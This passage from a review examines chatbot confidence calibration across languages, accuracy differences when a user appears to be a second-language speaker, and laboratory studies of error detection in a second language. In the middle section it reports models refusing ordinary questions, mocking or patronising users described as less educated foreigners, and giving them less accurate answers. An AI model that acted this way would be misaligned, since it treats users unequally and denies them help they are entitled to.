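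Part of the problem seems to arise late in the computation. A model processes text in a series of layers, and Zhou and colleagues measured confidence at the middle and later layers as well as at the last. In most languages other than English, at least one earlier layer was better calibrated than the last. For each language, they averaged the probabilities from the layers that were better calibrated than the last, which cut Llama 3's average ECE from 22.4 to 6.0. *Shared Doubt* (2026) finds that a detector trained on a model's internal signals in one language can predict which answers are right in others. A model may therefore contain better information about its errors than its output conveys, but only someone with access to its internals can extract it.

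Training may contribute too. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues found that after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the model's confidence can rise significantly even in low-resource languages. If its accuracy doesn't rise too, the model becomes more overconfident.

### Reasoning in English about a question in another language

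Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes in a different language from the question. *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of estimating a model's uncertainty in 22 languages, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. Such estimates are meant for deciding when a system should decline to answer. They were less reliable in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones when the model reasoned in the language of the question. Telling the model to reason in English, without translating the questions, substantially improved the estimates and closed the gap.

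The researchers conclude that models largely understand questions in low-resource languages but have trouble writing in them. This can't be the whole explanation, because models that write nothing, described below, also have poorly calibrated confidence in Tamil and Swahili. Still, the finding suggests a simple remedy, which is to have the chatbot reason in English and answer in the user's language. The drawback is that a Tamil speaker who wanted to check the reasoning would have to read it in English.

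Computed probabilities worked best for smaller models, while stated confidence worked best for larger ones. This helps users, who can't see a chatbot's probabilities but can ask how sure it is, provided that the number it gives means the same in their language as in others.

### Confidence thresholds chosen in English

Some systems act on a model's confidence automatically. An immigration office could, for example, send a chatbot's answer to the user if the chatbot's confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise pass the question to an official. If the office chooses the threshold by testing the chatbot on English questions, it may send users more errors in other languages.

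*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence with accuracy in 25 open models, most of them built on Gemma 4 or Qwen3.8, using matched questions in English and 13 other languages. These are decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. Companies use them to sort requests or block harmful ones. On average, accuracy was 3.5 points lower outside English, while confidence was only 1.8 points lower.

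For each model, they then found the threshold at which 95% of accepted English answers were right. At the same threshold, accuracy averaged 92.6% across the other languages, including 90.6% in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil. Out of 1,000 accepted answers, about 50 would be wrong in English and 100 in Tamil. In Malay, German, Spanish and French, between 62 and 66 would be wrong.

Choosing a separate threshold for each language fixes this, and 500 questions with known answers are enough to find one. But at 95% accuracy, the system accepts only 60% of its answers in Tamil, compared with 85% in English. Tamil speakers would be as safe from errors as English speakers, but would have to wait for an official much more often.

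Overconfidence in Tamil grew by 5.3 points in the models built on Qwen3.8, compared with 1.5 points in those built on Gemma 4. All eight Qwen3.8 models also lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 models lost between 2.9 and 5.7.

These gaps may be underestimates, because a language model had translated about a fifth of the non-English questions. In a separate check, the researchers gave the models human and machine translations of the same questions, and the models scored higher on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons. On a Tamil reading test, the gap with English was 15.3 points for the human translation and 6.2 for the machine translation. This result also casts doubt on the language-neutral part of MlingConf, whose non-English questions all came from GPT-4. People don't phrase their questions like a machine translation of English, so the gap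 in real use could be larger than the one Xue and colleagues measured.

### What "fairly certain" means on different tasks

Most users judge a chatbot's confidence by its wording. A phrase such as "fairly certain" has no fixed percentage attached, but it could still be useful if answers containing it were right equally often everywhere. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, call this share the phrase's marker confidence:

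marker confidence = right answers containing the phrase / all answers containing the phrase

If a model writes "fairly certain" in 50 answers and 40 of them are right, the phrase has a marker confidence of 80% for that model on that set of questions. Liu and colleagues calculated marker confidence for seven models, including GPT-4o, on seven sets of English questions covering subjects such as medicine, law, mathematics and common sense. They used the figures to predict accuracy on new questions. The average calibration error was about 8 points when the new questions came from the same set and about 18 when they came from a different one. For GPT-4o, the error rose only from 8.6 to 11.8.

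Even the ranking of the phrases by accuracy changed from one set to another. If "fairly certain" indicated higher accuracy than "probably" on one set, it often didn't on another. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.21.

This happens partly because a model doesn't change its wording enough when the questions get harder. If a model writes "fairly certain" in most of its answers, and gets 90% of trivia questions and 60% of legal questions right, then answers containing that phrase will be right roughly 90% of the time on trivia and 60% on law. Liu and colleagues found that marker confidence tended to rise and fall with a model's overall accuracy on a question set (the average correlation was 0.76).

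Switching languages could have the same effect as switching to harder questions. This is an inference, since Liu and colleagues tested only English phrases, but Krause and colleagues' results for Hindi fit it well. The Hindi answers were worded as confidently as the English ones, but their accuracy was 70 points lower.

A hedge or a percentage helps a reader only if it indicates the same accuracy in her language as in the language where she learned to trust it. Suppose a bilingual user finds that answers marked "fairly certain" are nearly always right in English, and so stops checking them. If Thai answers with the equivalent phrase are right two thirds of the time, her English experience will mislead her, even if she reads both languages perfectly. Even when the phrase is translated correctly, someone has to count how often the Thai answers that contain it are right. People may also interpret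 the same phrase differently in different languages, which would add a second source of error.

### Evidence on current models

Of the results above, Du and colleagues' come closest to testing current models. They found that confidence still falls less than accuracy outside English in recent open models, though these models are much smaller than the leading chatbots and don't write answers. MlingConf's findings on stated percentages come from GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, and the findings on phrases come from GPT-4o and older or smaller models, so the large gaps in both may not apply to frontier models in 2026.

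Such gaps are no longer possible on easy questions, because confidence can't exceed 100% and so a model's average overconfidence can't exceed its error rate. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94% on a translated exam in 42 languages, so its average overconfidence there was at most 6 points. Harder questions leave room for much more overconfidence. GPT-5.5 got 43% of the local questions in *MSQA* wrong. If it was sure of all its answers, its confidence was too high by more than 40 points.

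## Experiments that change only who is asking

A chatbot can give two people different answers to the same English question if one of them appears to be a second-language speaker, either because she says so or because her wording suggests it. Experiments have found differences in accuracy in both cases. The largest effects of a stated identity come from models released in 2024, and some of these effects reflect refusals or badly formatted replies rather than false answers.

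### Biographies placed before the question

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short user biography before each question and left the question unchanged. Their main experiment used four biographies. Sharon Williams is a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston. Anika Patel is an astrophysicist from Mumbai who writes "my English, not so perfect, yes?" Jimmy is from a small town in Texas and has little schooling. Alexei, from a Russian village, also has little schooling and writes in broken English.

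The multiple-choice questions came from TruthfulQA (817 questions targeting common misconceptions) and SciQ (1,000 questions on school science). The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. On TruthfulQA, all three were significantly less accurate for the non-native speakers than with no biography. On SciQ, Claude and Llama were also less accurate for them, but the drops were significant only at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1), and GPT-4 showed no significant drop. The university's summary, MIT News' *Study*, nevertheless reports significant drops for all three models on both sets.

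The paper gives the results by English proficiency only as a chart, but it gives numbers for a related experiment that varied education and country. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Biography | GPT-4, TruthfulQA | GPT-4, SciQ | Claude, TruthfulQA | Claude, SciQ | Llama, TruthfulQA | Llama, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 96.2 | 78.2 | 95.6 | 44.1 | 88.7 |
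| Educated American | 79.9 | 95.4 | 76.5 | 94.1 | 48.5 | 67.4 |
| Educated Iranian | 80.4 | 96.0 | 77.4 | 94.8 | 48.4 | 77.0 |
| Less educated American | 79.1 | 96.2 | 74.1 | 91.7 | 45.7 | 74.3 |
| Less educated Iranian | 80.2 | 95.4 | 66.2 | 69.3 | 50.1 | 66.0 |

GPT-4's scores hardly changed with the biographies. Claude's score on science questions fell 26 points for the less educated Iranian but less than 1 point for the educated one. Llama's science score fell 21 points for the educated American, so that drop can't be a penalty for being foreign. In another experiment, with biographies adapted from real PhD students' web pages, Llama scored about 90% on the same questions for educated Americans. Details such as the biography's length or the hobbies it mentioned may have affected Llama's score more than the person's identity did.

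A foreign user's biography did not always lower accuracy either. With the PhD students' biographies, Claude scored 72% to 76% on TruthfulQA for Iranian users and 81% to 82% for Chinese users, compared with 78% when given no biography.

### Refusals and mockery

Claude refused to answer 10.9% of questions from users described as less educated foreigners, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no biography. The rate was 3.8% for educated foreigners and 3.0% for less educated Americans, so it rose substantially only when the two traits were combined. GPT-4 almost never refused, and Llama refused less than 2% of the time for every group. Claude correctly told other users on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, but it told a user described as a Russian villager that the question had nothing to do with fishing or old cars.

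Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. Some correct answers were mocking too. Claude imitated Alexei's English when telling him that a bar graph was the right choice.

In other replies, Claude seems to have taken the biography as a role to play. In one, it wrote that "this ol' boy's expertise lies more in automotive repair", which is how Jimmy might talk about himself. A model playing a man with little schooling will also get more science questions wrong. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from Claude mistaking the user's biography for its own role, rather than from giving worse answers to certain users.

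The accuracy figures count refusals as failures. This is reasonable for measuring how useful a chatbot is, but a refusal can't mislead anyone. The paper reports refusal rates only as averages over several biographies, so it is unclear how much of Claude's 26-point drop came from false answers.

### Similar tests on newer models

The paper first appeared in June 2024. By the time its lead author presented it at the AAAI conference in January 2026, newer models had replaced all three that it tested. Nobody appears to have published an exact repeat on newer models. The closest test, *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), put descriptions of the asker before factual questions and instructed six models to answer objectively. Many of the descriptions were irrelevant to the question.

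Adding an irrelevant description of the user to trivia questions cut Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy from 88% to 60%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost only half a percentage point, and DeepSeek-R1 lost nothing. On biomedical research questions, such descriptions still lowered the accuracy of newer models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet falling from 53% to 44% and Llama 4 from 49% to 45%. Many failures were again refusals. When asked who invented the hovercraft, one model replied that the question seemed unrelated to the user's background as a professional swimmer from Colombia.

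None of the descriptions mentioned a first language, but some implied a reading level. On graduate-level science questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% for people with basic reading skills and 54% for advanced readers. On trivia, it scored the same for both groups. The paper's example of a basic reader is "a young student", so the model may have been simplifying its answers for a child, though an adult who reads English at a basic level may be an expert in the subject she is asking about.

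Even one line about the user can slightly change a chatbot's accuracy. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 identities based on traits such as religion, age and education, but not language. Llama 3.3's accuracy on TruthfulQA varied by up to 3.8% across these identities. A classifier trained on the model's internal signals could tell true answers from false ones equally well for every identity, which suggests that the model had the same knowledge but used it differently. Removing irrelevant personal details from questions before the model answered reduced the variation between identities by 77% on average across several models and tests.

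### Prompts from native and non-native writers

Most people don't describe their background when they ask a question. For *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) instead collected 12,519 prompts from 124 people, with about a third of the prompts written by native English speakers. Each writer saw an incomplete task and the answer the model was supposed to give, then filled the gap to produce that answer. For example, a writer shown a five-star rating might have to write a food review to match it.

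Accuracy in this study is the share of prompts for which the model gave the intended answer. A wrong answer usually means that the model misunderstood the writer or the writer made a mistake, rather than that the model stated a false fact. On objective tasks, such as choosing the sentence that fits a story, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and a small Qwen model were about 1 point more accurate for native speakers. On subjective tasks the same models did better for non-native speakers, and in text generation all five models did slightly better for them. When paraphrasing, for instance, non-native writers kept closer to the original sentence, which may have made the intended meaning easier for the model to recover.

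Most of the writers rated their own English at C1 or C2, the two highest levels. The small gap on objective tasks is therefore weak evidence about intermediate learners, whose questions are likely to be harder to understand.

### Telling the model that the writer is non-native

Reusens and colleagues also told the models to respond as if to a native or a non-native speaker, and sometimes gave them the wrong label. They call the result an anchoring effect, a psychology term for the tendency of early information to pull later judgements towards it. The table shows percentage accuracy on the objective tasks.

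| Model | Native writer, labelled native | Native writer, labelled non-native | Non-native writer, labelled native | Non-native writer, labelled non-native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 84 | 83 | 83 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 94 | 93 | 93 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87 | 85 | 86 | 84 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 88 | 63 | 87 | 63 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 83 | 83 | 83 | 82 |

The non-native label lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's score by about 25 points regardless of who had written the prompt, while the writer's real background made a difference of at most 1 point. In the other four models, the label lowered scores by 2 points or less.

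Sonnet's drop occurred because, with the non-native label, the model answered hundreds of prompts in Spanish and a few in French or Indonesian, regardless of the writer's first language. GPT-3.5 sometimes repeated the instructions, and Haiku discussed the options instead of picking one. These replies are unhelpful, but a user would notice that something had gone wrong.

There is weaker evidence that models react the same way when they infer a writer's background themselves. The researchers asked each model to guess whether the writer was a native speaker before doing the task. GPT-4o guessed correctly for only 436 of the 8,255 non-native prompts and 114 of the 4,264 native ones, and many of its other guesses were undecided. This is unsurprising, since most prompts were about a sentence long and came from people with excellent English. Where GPT-4o guessed correctly, it was 82% accurate on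 the task for both groups. GPT-3.5 was 3 points more accurate for native writers, and Haiku was 19 points more accurate for non-native ones.

### Unclear wording without a stated identity

A biography in broken English changes the information the model has about the user, but the question after it is still in standard English. In real use, the question itself may be hard to follow. Haq and Saldías (2026) found in *Dialect vs Demographics* that stating an identity and showing it through dialect affected two small models differently, so results from biographies may not carry over to natural writing.

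The effect of second-language wording could be large. In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite six benchmarks in the English of learners from ten first-language backgrounds, at basic (A) and intermediate (B) levels. Across the seven models they tested, accuracy fell by up to 46.3%. This largest drop may partly reflect damage to the questions. A second model checked that each change preserved the meaning, but in one of the paper's examples, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" became "Joe has twice many car Robert", which might make a human reader hesitate too.

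Other simulations found smaller effects. In *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025), spelling errors did the most harm, while the simplified sentences typical of second-language writers did little. The errors mostly made models worse at following instructions and did little to reduce translation quality.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) translated real Chinese requests for writing help into English of varying quality and gave them to 34 open models. They graded each request from 1 to 4 on content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation). A one-point improvement in one grade raised response quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.21 points for making a model ten times larger. Content and mechanics mattered more than vocabulary and grammar. But a low content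 grade meant vague or undeveloped ideas, so some of these requests may have given the model less information. An AI judge scored the responses, and its scores agreed only moderately with human ones (a correlation of 0.55). Zhou, Lin and Jurgens didn't check whether factual claims were true.

### How to separate identity from clarity

To find out why a second-language user gets a worse answer, researchers would need several versions of the same question, each changing one thing. The examples here are invented.

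| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Standard | I have lived in Ireland for six years, the first three as a student. Can I apply for citizenship? |
| Stated identity | English is my second language. I have lived in Ireland for six years, the first three as a student. Can I apply for citizenship? |
| Second-language wording | I live in Ireland since six years, the first three like student. I can apply for citizenship? |
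| Missing information | I have lived in Ireland for six years. Can I apply for citizenship? |

If only the stated identity lowered accuracy, the model would be reacting to the label. Another version with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I enjoy cooking", would show whether any extra text had the same effect, as it may have for Llama 3. If accuracy fell only for the second-language wording, the model could be reacting to signs of a foreign writer or having difficulty understanding her. To tell these apart, native speakers could rewrite the question with typing errors that make it equally hard to read but don't suggest a foreign writer. A drop caused by missing information would have nothing to do with identity, and the chatbot would do best to ask what permission she held.

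The remedies differ as well. Removing personal details might stop the model from reacting to the label, but it could also remove a fact the answer depends on, such as the user's nationality. Correcting the user's grammar before the model answers might help with unclear wording, if the correction doesn't change the meaning. The test would also need many real second-language writers, including intermediate ones, and would have to count false answers separately from refusals.

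### More errors for readers who may notice fewer

If these differences persist in current models, people who find it harder to spot errors in English may also receive more of them. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong answers to 6% of native speakers' questions and 7% of second-language users' questions, which is the gap for GPT-4o in the label experiment. If native speakers miss 50% of the errors and second-language users miss 60%, native speakers would have undetected errors in 3.0% of their answers and second-language users in 4.2%. If the chatbot's error rate were 6% for both groups, the second figure would be 3.6%.

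The shares of missed errors in this example are invented, because neither Poole-Dayan and colleagues nor Reusens and colleagues measured whether readers noticed the errors. Some errors, such as an unexpected reply in Spanish, would be easy to spot. A false answer to a TruthfulQA question is harder to catch, because it often repeats a misconception that the reader may share. Misunderstandings probably fall in between. The user knows what she meant to ask, but the reply may not show that the model misunderstood her. In the Chinese-to-English experiment, the models' responses contained few grammar or spelling errors even when the requests contained many, so a reply to a misunderstood question could read as smoothly as any other.

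## Laboratory studies of error detection in a second language

Psychologists and linguists have studied whether people miss more errors when reading in a second language, using short texts and no AI. The researchers write or select the statements, so they know which are false, and they compare people using a first language with people using a second. The results conflict. In two large experiments, people were worse at telling true news from false in a foreign language, but in another study, second-language readers of English caught slightly more false statements than native speakers.

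### Two rival predictions

According to the mental-load account, readers who have to work out words and grammar in a second language have less attention left for comparing a sentence with what they know, so they should miss more errors. The disadvantage should be largest for people with low proficiency.

The idea that people read more carefully in a second language comes from research on decisions. In one thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a footbridge into its path. More people say they would push him when they answer in a foreign language. Many psychologists think this happens because a foreign language weakens quick, intuitive reactions and leaves more room for slow reasoning. If so, a second-language reader should be less likely to accept a false statement just because it sounds familiar.

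Dias Costa (2026), in *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational*, disputes that explanation and argues that people choose differently because reasoning in a foreign language takes effort. She cites studies in which a foreign language weakened people's concern for both moral rules and consequences. She also notes that experiments have generally not found the extra deliberation that the careful-reading account assumes. Her subject is moral judgement, though, so people could still read factual claims more carefully in a second language.

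A second-language reader may take longer because she is struggling or because she is checking for errors, so researchers have to count how many she catches.

### Noticing that Moses was not on the Ark

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two". They know the Ark was Noah's but don't notice the wrong name. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. It is a useful test because it separates noticing an error from knowing the facts.

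*The how and the when of semantic illusions* (Fernandes, Gomes and colleagues, 2024) reviews explanations for the Moses illusion. In the original experiments, published in 1981, people fell for the illusion even when they read the question aloud, so they hadn't skipped the name. They noticed the error easily when the question named George Washington instead of Moses. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures, and readers seem to accept a word that roughly fits the context without matching it exactly against memory. Many chatbot errors are of this kind. In a sentence about Irish citizenship, for example, "legal residence" fits almost as well as "reckonable residence".

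Dhaene, Dirix and colleagues (2021), in *Moses or Noah?*, tracked the eye movements of Dutch speakers with good English as they answered questions with and without such errors in both languages. The participants missed the error in more than half of the trials, and more often in English. They also read more slowly in English, but their eyes moved over the wrong words in much the same way in both languages. There is therefore little sign that they used the extra time to inspect those words, which favours the mental-load account.

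Fernandes and colleagues count a 2015 experiment at the University of Trento as finding no difference between languages. In that experiment, 74 Italian students of German answered the Moses question. Of the 37 who read it in Italian, 13 gave the right answer, "can't say", compared with 6 of the 37 who read it in German. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.062). With one question per student, the experiment was unlikely to detect anything but a very large effect, so it is poor evidence that students catch the error equally often in both languages. The result does count against the careful-reading account, which predicts more right answers in German.

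Fernandes and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 40 people who grew up speaking Portuguese. Twenty-one had learned German before age 10, and 19 as teenagers at school. They read sentences in both languages one segment at a time, without being able to go back, and said whether each made sense. Half of the test sentences contained a wrong word, such as one in which the authorities bury "the survivors" of a plane crash. The researchers also tested participants' general knowledge and left out sentences about facts a participant didn't know.

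The illusion occurred in both languages but was stronger in Portuguese, where the odds of an error were about 3.6 times as high for sentences with a wrong word as for correct ones. In German, they were about 1.8 times as high. Taken at face value, this means that people were less easily fooled in German, their second language.

But this comparison also depends on how often people reject correct sentences. Suppose a reader accepts 35% of the wrong sentences and rejects 10% of the correct ones in Portuguese, but accepts 40% and rejects 25% in German. She does worse in German on both kinds of sentence, yet the gap between her two error rates shrinks from 25 points to 15. In the study, people who had learned German as teenagers accepted 43% of the wrong German sentences, compared with about 33% for both early learners and native speakers. These groups were small, and the study had only a 20%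 to 78% chance of detecting effects on error rates of the size it observed. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that people detect such errors equally well in both languages, but their data are also compatible with a moderate disadvantage for late learners.

The form of the task may also matter. In a 2017 master's thesis by Vaessen, summarised by Fernandes and colleagues, Dutch speakers missed more errors in English than in Dutch when they heard the sentences, but about as many in both languages when they read them one word at a time. Their level of English made no difference in either experiment.

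### Sensitivity and response bias

A reader can catch more errors by getting better at recognising them or by becoming more suspicious of everything. Researchers use signal detection theory to measure the first as sensitivity and the second as response bias.

Suppose three people each judge 100 false and 100 true headlines. The numbers are invented.

| Reader | False headlines rejected | True headlines rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
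|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Bea | 85% | 50% | 1.04 | −0.52 |
| Carla | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |

The two measures are calculated as follows:

d′ = z(false headlines rejected) − z(true headlines rejected)

c = −½ × [z(false headlines rejected) + z(true headlines rejected)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 70% into 0.52 and 30% into −0.52. A d′ of zero means the reader is guessing. A negative c means she leans towards rejecting headlines, and a positive c means she leans towards believing them.

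Bea catches more false headlines than Anna, but only because she rejects more headlines, both true and false. Her sensitivity is almost the same as Anna's. Carla is no more trusting or suspicious than Anna, but she is worse at telling true headlines from false ones. A test with only false headlines would rank Bea first, and it could not show whether Carla was less sensitive or just more trusting.

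A warning to be more sceptical could help someone who believes too much, but it would do little for Carla, who would catch more false headlines only by rejecting more true ones.

### Judging news in a foreign language

The best evidence for lower sensitivity comes from *People are worse at detecting fake news in their foreign language* (Muda, Pennycook and colleagues, 2023). They ran two experiments with 570 proficient bilinguals in total, and published their plans for both before collecting data (preregistration). Each participant judged headlines in both languages, so differences in schooling or income can't explain a gap between the languages.

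In both experiments, participants found false headlines more believable in the foreign language. They found true headlines less believable in the first experiment, which used international news, and equally believable in the second, which used more local news. True and false headlines were therefore harder to tell apart in the foreign language. A general increase in suspicion would have lowered belief in false headlines, and a general increase in trust would have raised belief in true ones. Muda and colleagues' signal detection analysis confirmed that sensitivity was lower and that a change in how people chose to respond did not explain the result.

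The disadvantage was no smaller for people who scored well on cognitive reflection, the tendency to question an intuitive answer, and it did not depend on how emotionally arousing the news was. The participants were proficient, so people with weaker language skills might be at a greater disadvantage, but the experiments did not test this.

*Language does not modulate fake news credibility, but emotion does* reports the opposite result. In two experiments, university students found fake news stories about equally credible whether they read them in their native language or a foreign one. The researchers used Bayesian statistics, which can provide evidence that there is no difference, whereas a conventional test can only fail to find one. Both experiments provided such evidence. In the second, credibility was strongly related to the negative emotions a story aroused, regardless of its language.

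This result conflicts with Muda and colleagues, who found that people believed false headlines more in a foreign language. One possible reason is that stories are longer than headlines, so they give readers more details to compare and more chances to recover from a misunderstood word. The samples, languages and news items also differed. Equal belief in fake stories does not establish that people are equally good at telling them from true ones, since that also depends on how much they believe the true ones.

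### Language as a sign of who is speaking

The language of a text can also affect whether people believe it, even when they read that language fluently. *How language shapes belief in misinformation* describes a ten-week survey experiment conducted in 2024 in Ukraine, where most people are fluent in both Ukrainian and Russian. The 1,897 participants rated the accuracy of recent news articles on a four-point scale. The researchers randomly chose whether each article appeared in Ukrainian or Russian, and three professional fact-checkers judged whether it was true.

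People who preferred Ukrainian were less likely to believe articles in Russian, whether the articles were true or false. Their ratings of false articles fell by 0.18 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation. People who preferred Russian believed false articles more when they were in Ukrainian, by 0.15 points, although this result was less robust.

Neither account of second-language reading predicts opposite effects in two groups who are fluent in both languages. A more likely explanation is that Ukrainians treated the language as a clue to the source. Two years into Russia's full-scale invasion, many probably associated articles in Russian with propaganda. Those who preferred Ukrainian rejected more articles in Russian, both true and false, but were no better at telling true from false, so the language changed their response bias.

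Chatbot users may react to language in a similar way. An immigrant might trust an answer in English more because English is the language of the immigration office, or less because she has had bad experiences there. An experiment that compares English answers with answers in her first language would have to separate this reaction from any difficulty in reading.

### Second-language readers who caught more errors

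*At-Issueness in Misinformation Detection*, a preregistered study presented in 2026, provides the clearest result in favour of careful reading. It recruited 200 native and 200 non-native speakers of the test language online. Each participant read a short crime report, then a dialogue in which a policeman questions an informant, and judged whether the informant's answer was true. Six of the twelve answers contained false information.

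Sometimes the false detail directly answered the question, which linguists call being "at issue", and sometimes it was in the background. For example, suppose the report says that the thief escaped in a blue van. If the policeman asks what the thief was driving and the informant says "a red car", the error is at issue. If he asks where the thief went and the informant says "the man in the red car drove north", the same error is in the background.

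Both groups missed far more errors in the background. The non-native speakers were slower than the native speakers and slightly more accurate (p = 0.029). The researchers suggest that the effort of reading a second language may have made people think more analytically.

Proficiency complicates this explanation, because if difficulty itself made people careful, the readers with the most difficulty should have gained the most. The non-native speakers also took a vocabulary test, and those with higher scores were faster and more accurate. When the researchers split the group at a score of 70 out of 100, the more proficient non-native readers were the most accurate of all. The less proficient readers did about as well as native speakers on errors that were at issue, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of error.

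The advantage over native speakers may have other causes. People who know a second language well and sign up for online studies in it may be better educated or more motivated than the average native speaker. They may also have been more inclined to answer "false", which would raise their score on false statements without making them better at telling true statements from false ones. Muda and colleagues avoided the first problem by testing the same people in both languages.

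### False memories in Mandarin and English

Grant, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested the careful-reading account on memory in *Foreign Language Reduces False Memories by Increasing Memory Monitoring*. They expected people to check their memories more carefully when using a foreign language. Each of their two experiments had 120 native Mandarin speakers, who rated their own English at a little over 5 out of 7.

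In the first experiment, participants listened to lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and wrote down the words they remembered. People often recall a related word that was not on the list, in this case "sleep". The researchers also asked participants to write in a separate column any words that came to mind but had not been on the list.

The related word came to mind for 39% of the lists in English and 30% in Mandarin. When it did, participants correctly put it in the "not on the list" column more often in English (58% compared with 45%), which supports the idea that they checked more carefully in English. But the more careful checking only made up for the larger number of false candidates, and participants falsely remembered the word for nearly the same share of lists in English (16%) as in Mandarin (17%). They also remembered fewer of the real words in English (48%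 compared with 58%), so their memory was not more accurate overall.

The second experiment is closer to reading a false chatbot answer. Participants watched two silent films of crimes, then heard an account of one in Mandarin and of the other in English. Some details in the accounts were false, such as two suits of armour where the film had shown two Greek statues. Others were vague, for comparison, such as "two large objects". Participants then said whether they had seen particular things in the films. The table shows how often they said yes.

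| Question about | Mandarin | English |
|---|---|---|
| A false detail that the account had stated | 60% | 52% |
| A false detail that the account had left vague | 43% | 56% |
| A true detail that the account had stated | 75% | 67% |
| A true detail that the account had not mentioned | 62% | 63% |

Hearing a false detail in Mandarin raised the share of people who "remembered" it by 17 points, but hearing one in English had no such effect. Grant and colleagues conclude that a foreign language protects people from misinformation.

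The rest of the table weakens this conclusion. Much of the change comes from the vague details, where people accepted more false suggestions in English than in Mandarin. Averaged over both kinds of false detail, they were wrong about equally often in the two languages. They were also less likely in English to accept true details that the account had stated. The gap in acceptance between true and false stated details was 15 points in both languages (a d′ of about 0.4 in each). This comparison is rough because the questions about true and false details were different, but the difference between languages looks like a change in response bias, with the English account influencing people less whether it was right or wrong.

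Careful checking could explain this, but so could poor comprehension. Someone who misses the phrase "suits of armour" in a spoken English account can't be misled by it, and she can't learn from true details she misses either. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the Mandarin account may have been more convincing or memorable. They also cite two earlier experiments on bilingual witnesses. In one, people were more easily misled in their less proficient language, and in the other, language made no difference.

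### Noticing words that express doubt

Readers who can't judge a claim themselves may still notice that the writer is unsure of it. Linguists have suggested that second-language readers overlook hedges such as "may" and "appears to", an idea known as the lexical invisibility hypothesis. The evidence comes from small studies of academic English.

In a study published in 2000, 14 Cantonese-speaking undergraduates read an academic text and then described what they had been thinking as they read. They generally paid attention to boosters, the words that express certainty, but seemed to notice hedges less. If this is typical, a text will seem more certain to learners than its author intended, because they notice words like "clearly" more than words like "might". But 14 students are too few to establish how common this is, and people don't mention everything they notice when they describe their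 thoughts.

Alonso Alonso, Alonso Alonso and Torrado Mariñas (2012), in *Hedging*, tested 30 researchers with upper-intermediate English at a Spanish university. In one task, the researchers underlined words in a passage about a vocabulary test. Fewer than half underlined any given hedge, ranging from 14 of the 30 for "seemed to be" to 7 for "indicates".

This evidence is weaker than it appears. The instructions, without mentioning doubt, were to underline words that made the text sound academic. A reader could understand "might" perfectly and leave it unmarked because it is an everyday word. Some of the expressions counted as hedges, such as "the results indicate", express little doubt. The study also had no comparison group of native speakers, who might have underlined just as few.

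In the other task, which better shows what these readers understood, they compared a hedged and an unhedged version of the same passage and chose the more academic one. Sixteen of the 30 chose the hedged version. Those who preferred the unhedged version called it "more conclusive", "more assertive" or "less uncertain". They had evidently noticed the hedges and understood that these expressed uncertainty, but took them as a sign of weak writing. Alonso Alonso and colleagues attribute this to Spanish academic style, which favours direct claims.

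A reader with the same attitude might think less of a chatbot that writes "I'm not certain, but" and put more trust in a confident wrong answer. Better English would not help her, because she already understands the words.

Readers may also notice a hedge but misjudge its strength. Takimoto (2015), in *Assertions and lexical invisibility in EFL learners' academic essays*, found that Japanese learners of English had more trouble than native speakers in recognising the function of words for possibility and probability, and misinterpreted their meanings. In their own essays, the learners used more boosters than hedges, while native speakers used more hedges than boosters. For a chatbot user, reading "possibly" as "probably" could matter as much as missing the word. None of these studies measured whether readers acted on a hedged claim. That would require an experiment on reliance.

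### From short texts to a chatbot's answer

The Moses, police and film experiments all concern one step in catching an error, comparing a claim with what one already knows. The participants knew about Noah, or had just read the report or watched the film. The results apply best to a user who asks a chatbot about a familiar subject, such as a student who has heard about the rules for her visa. The news experiments are closer to the case of a user who doesn't know the answer and has to judge whether the chatbot's reply sounds plausible. The hedging studies concern only the search for signs of doubt. None of the experiments let people look anything up, so they can't show whether second-language users check more to make up for what they miss.

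The errors in the Moses experiments closely resemble most errors in a modern chatbot's English, because both fit their sentences and break no rules of grammar. Both native and second-language readers missed more errors when these were presented as background information, and this probably applies to chatbot answers too. A chatbot might answer a question about fees by writing "Since your student years count towards the five, you can apply now and pay the fee online". The user asked about the fee and is likely to check that part, but the sentence treats the false claim about student years as already settled.

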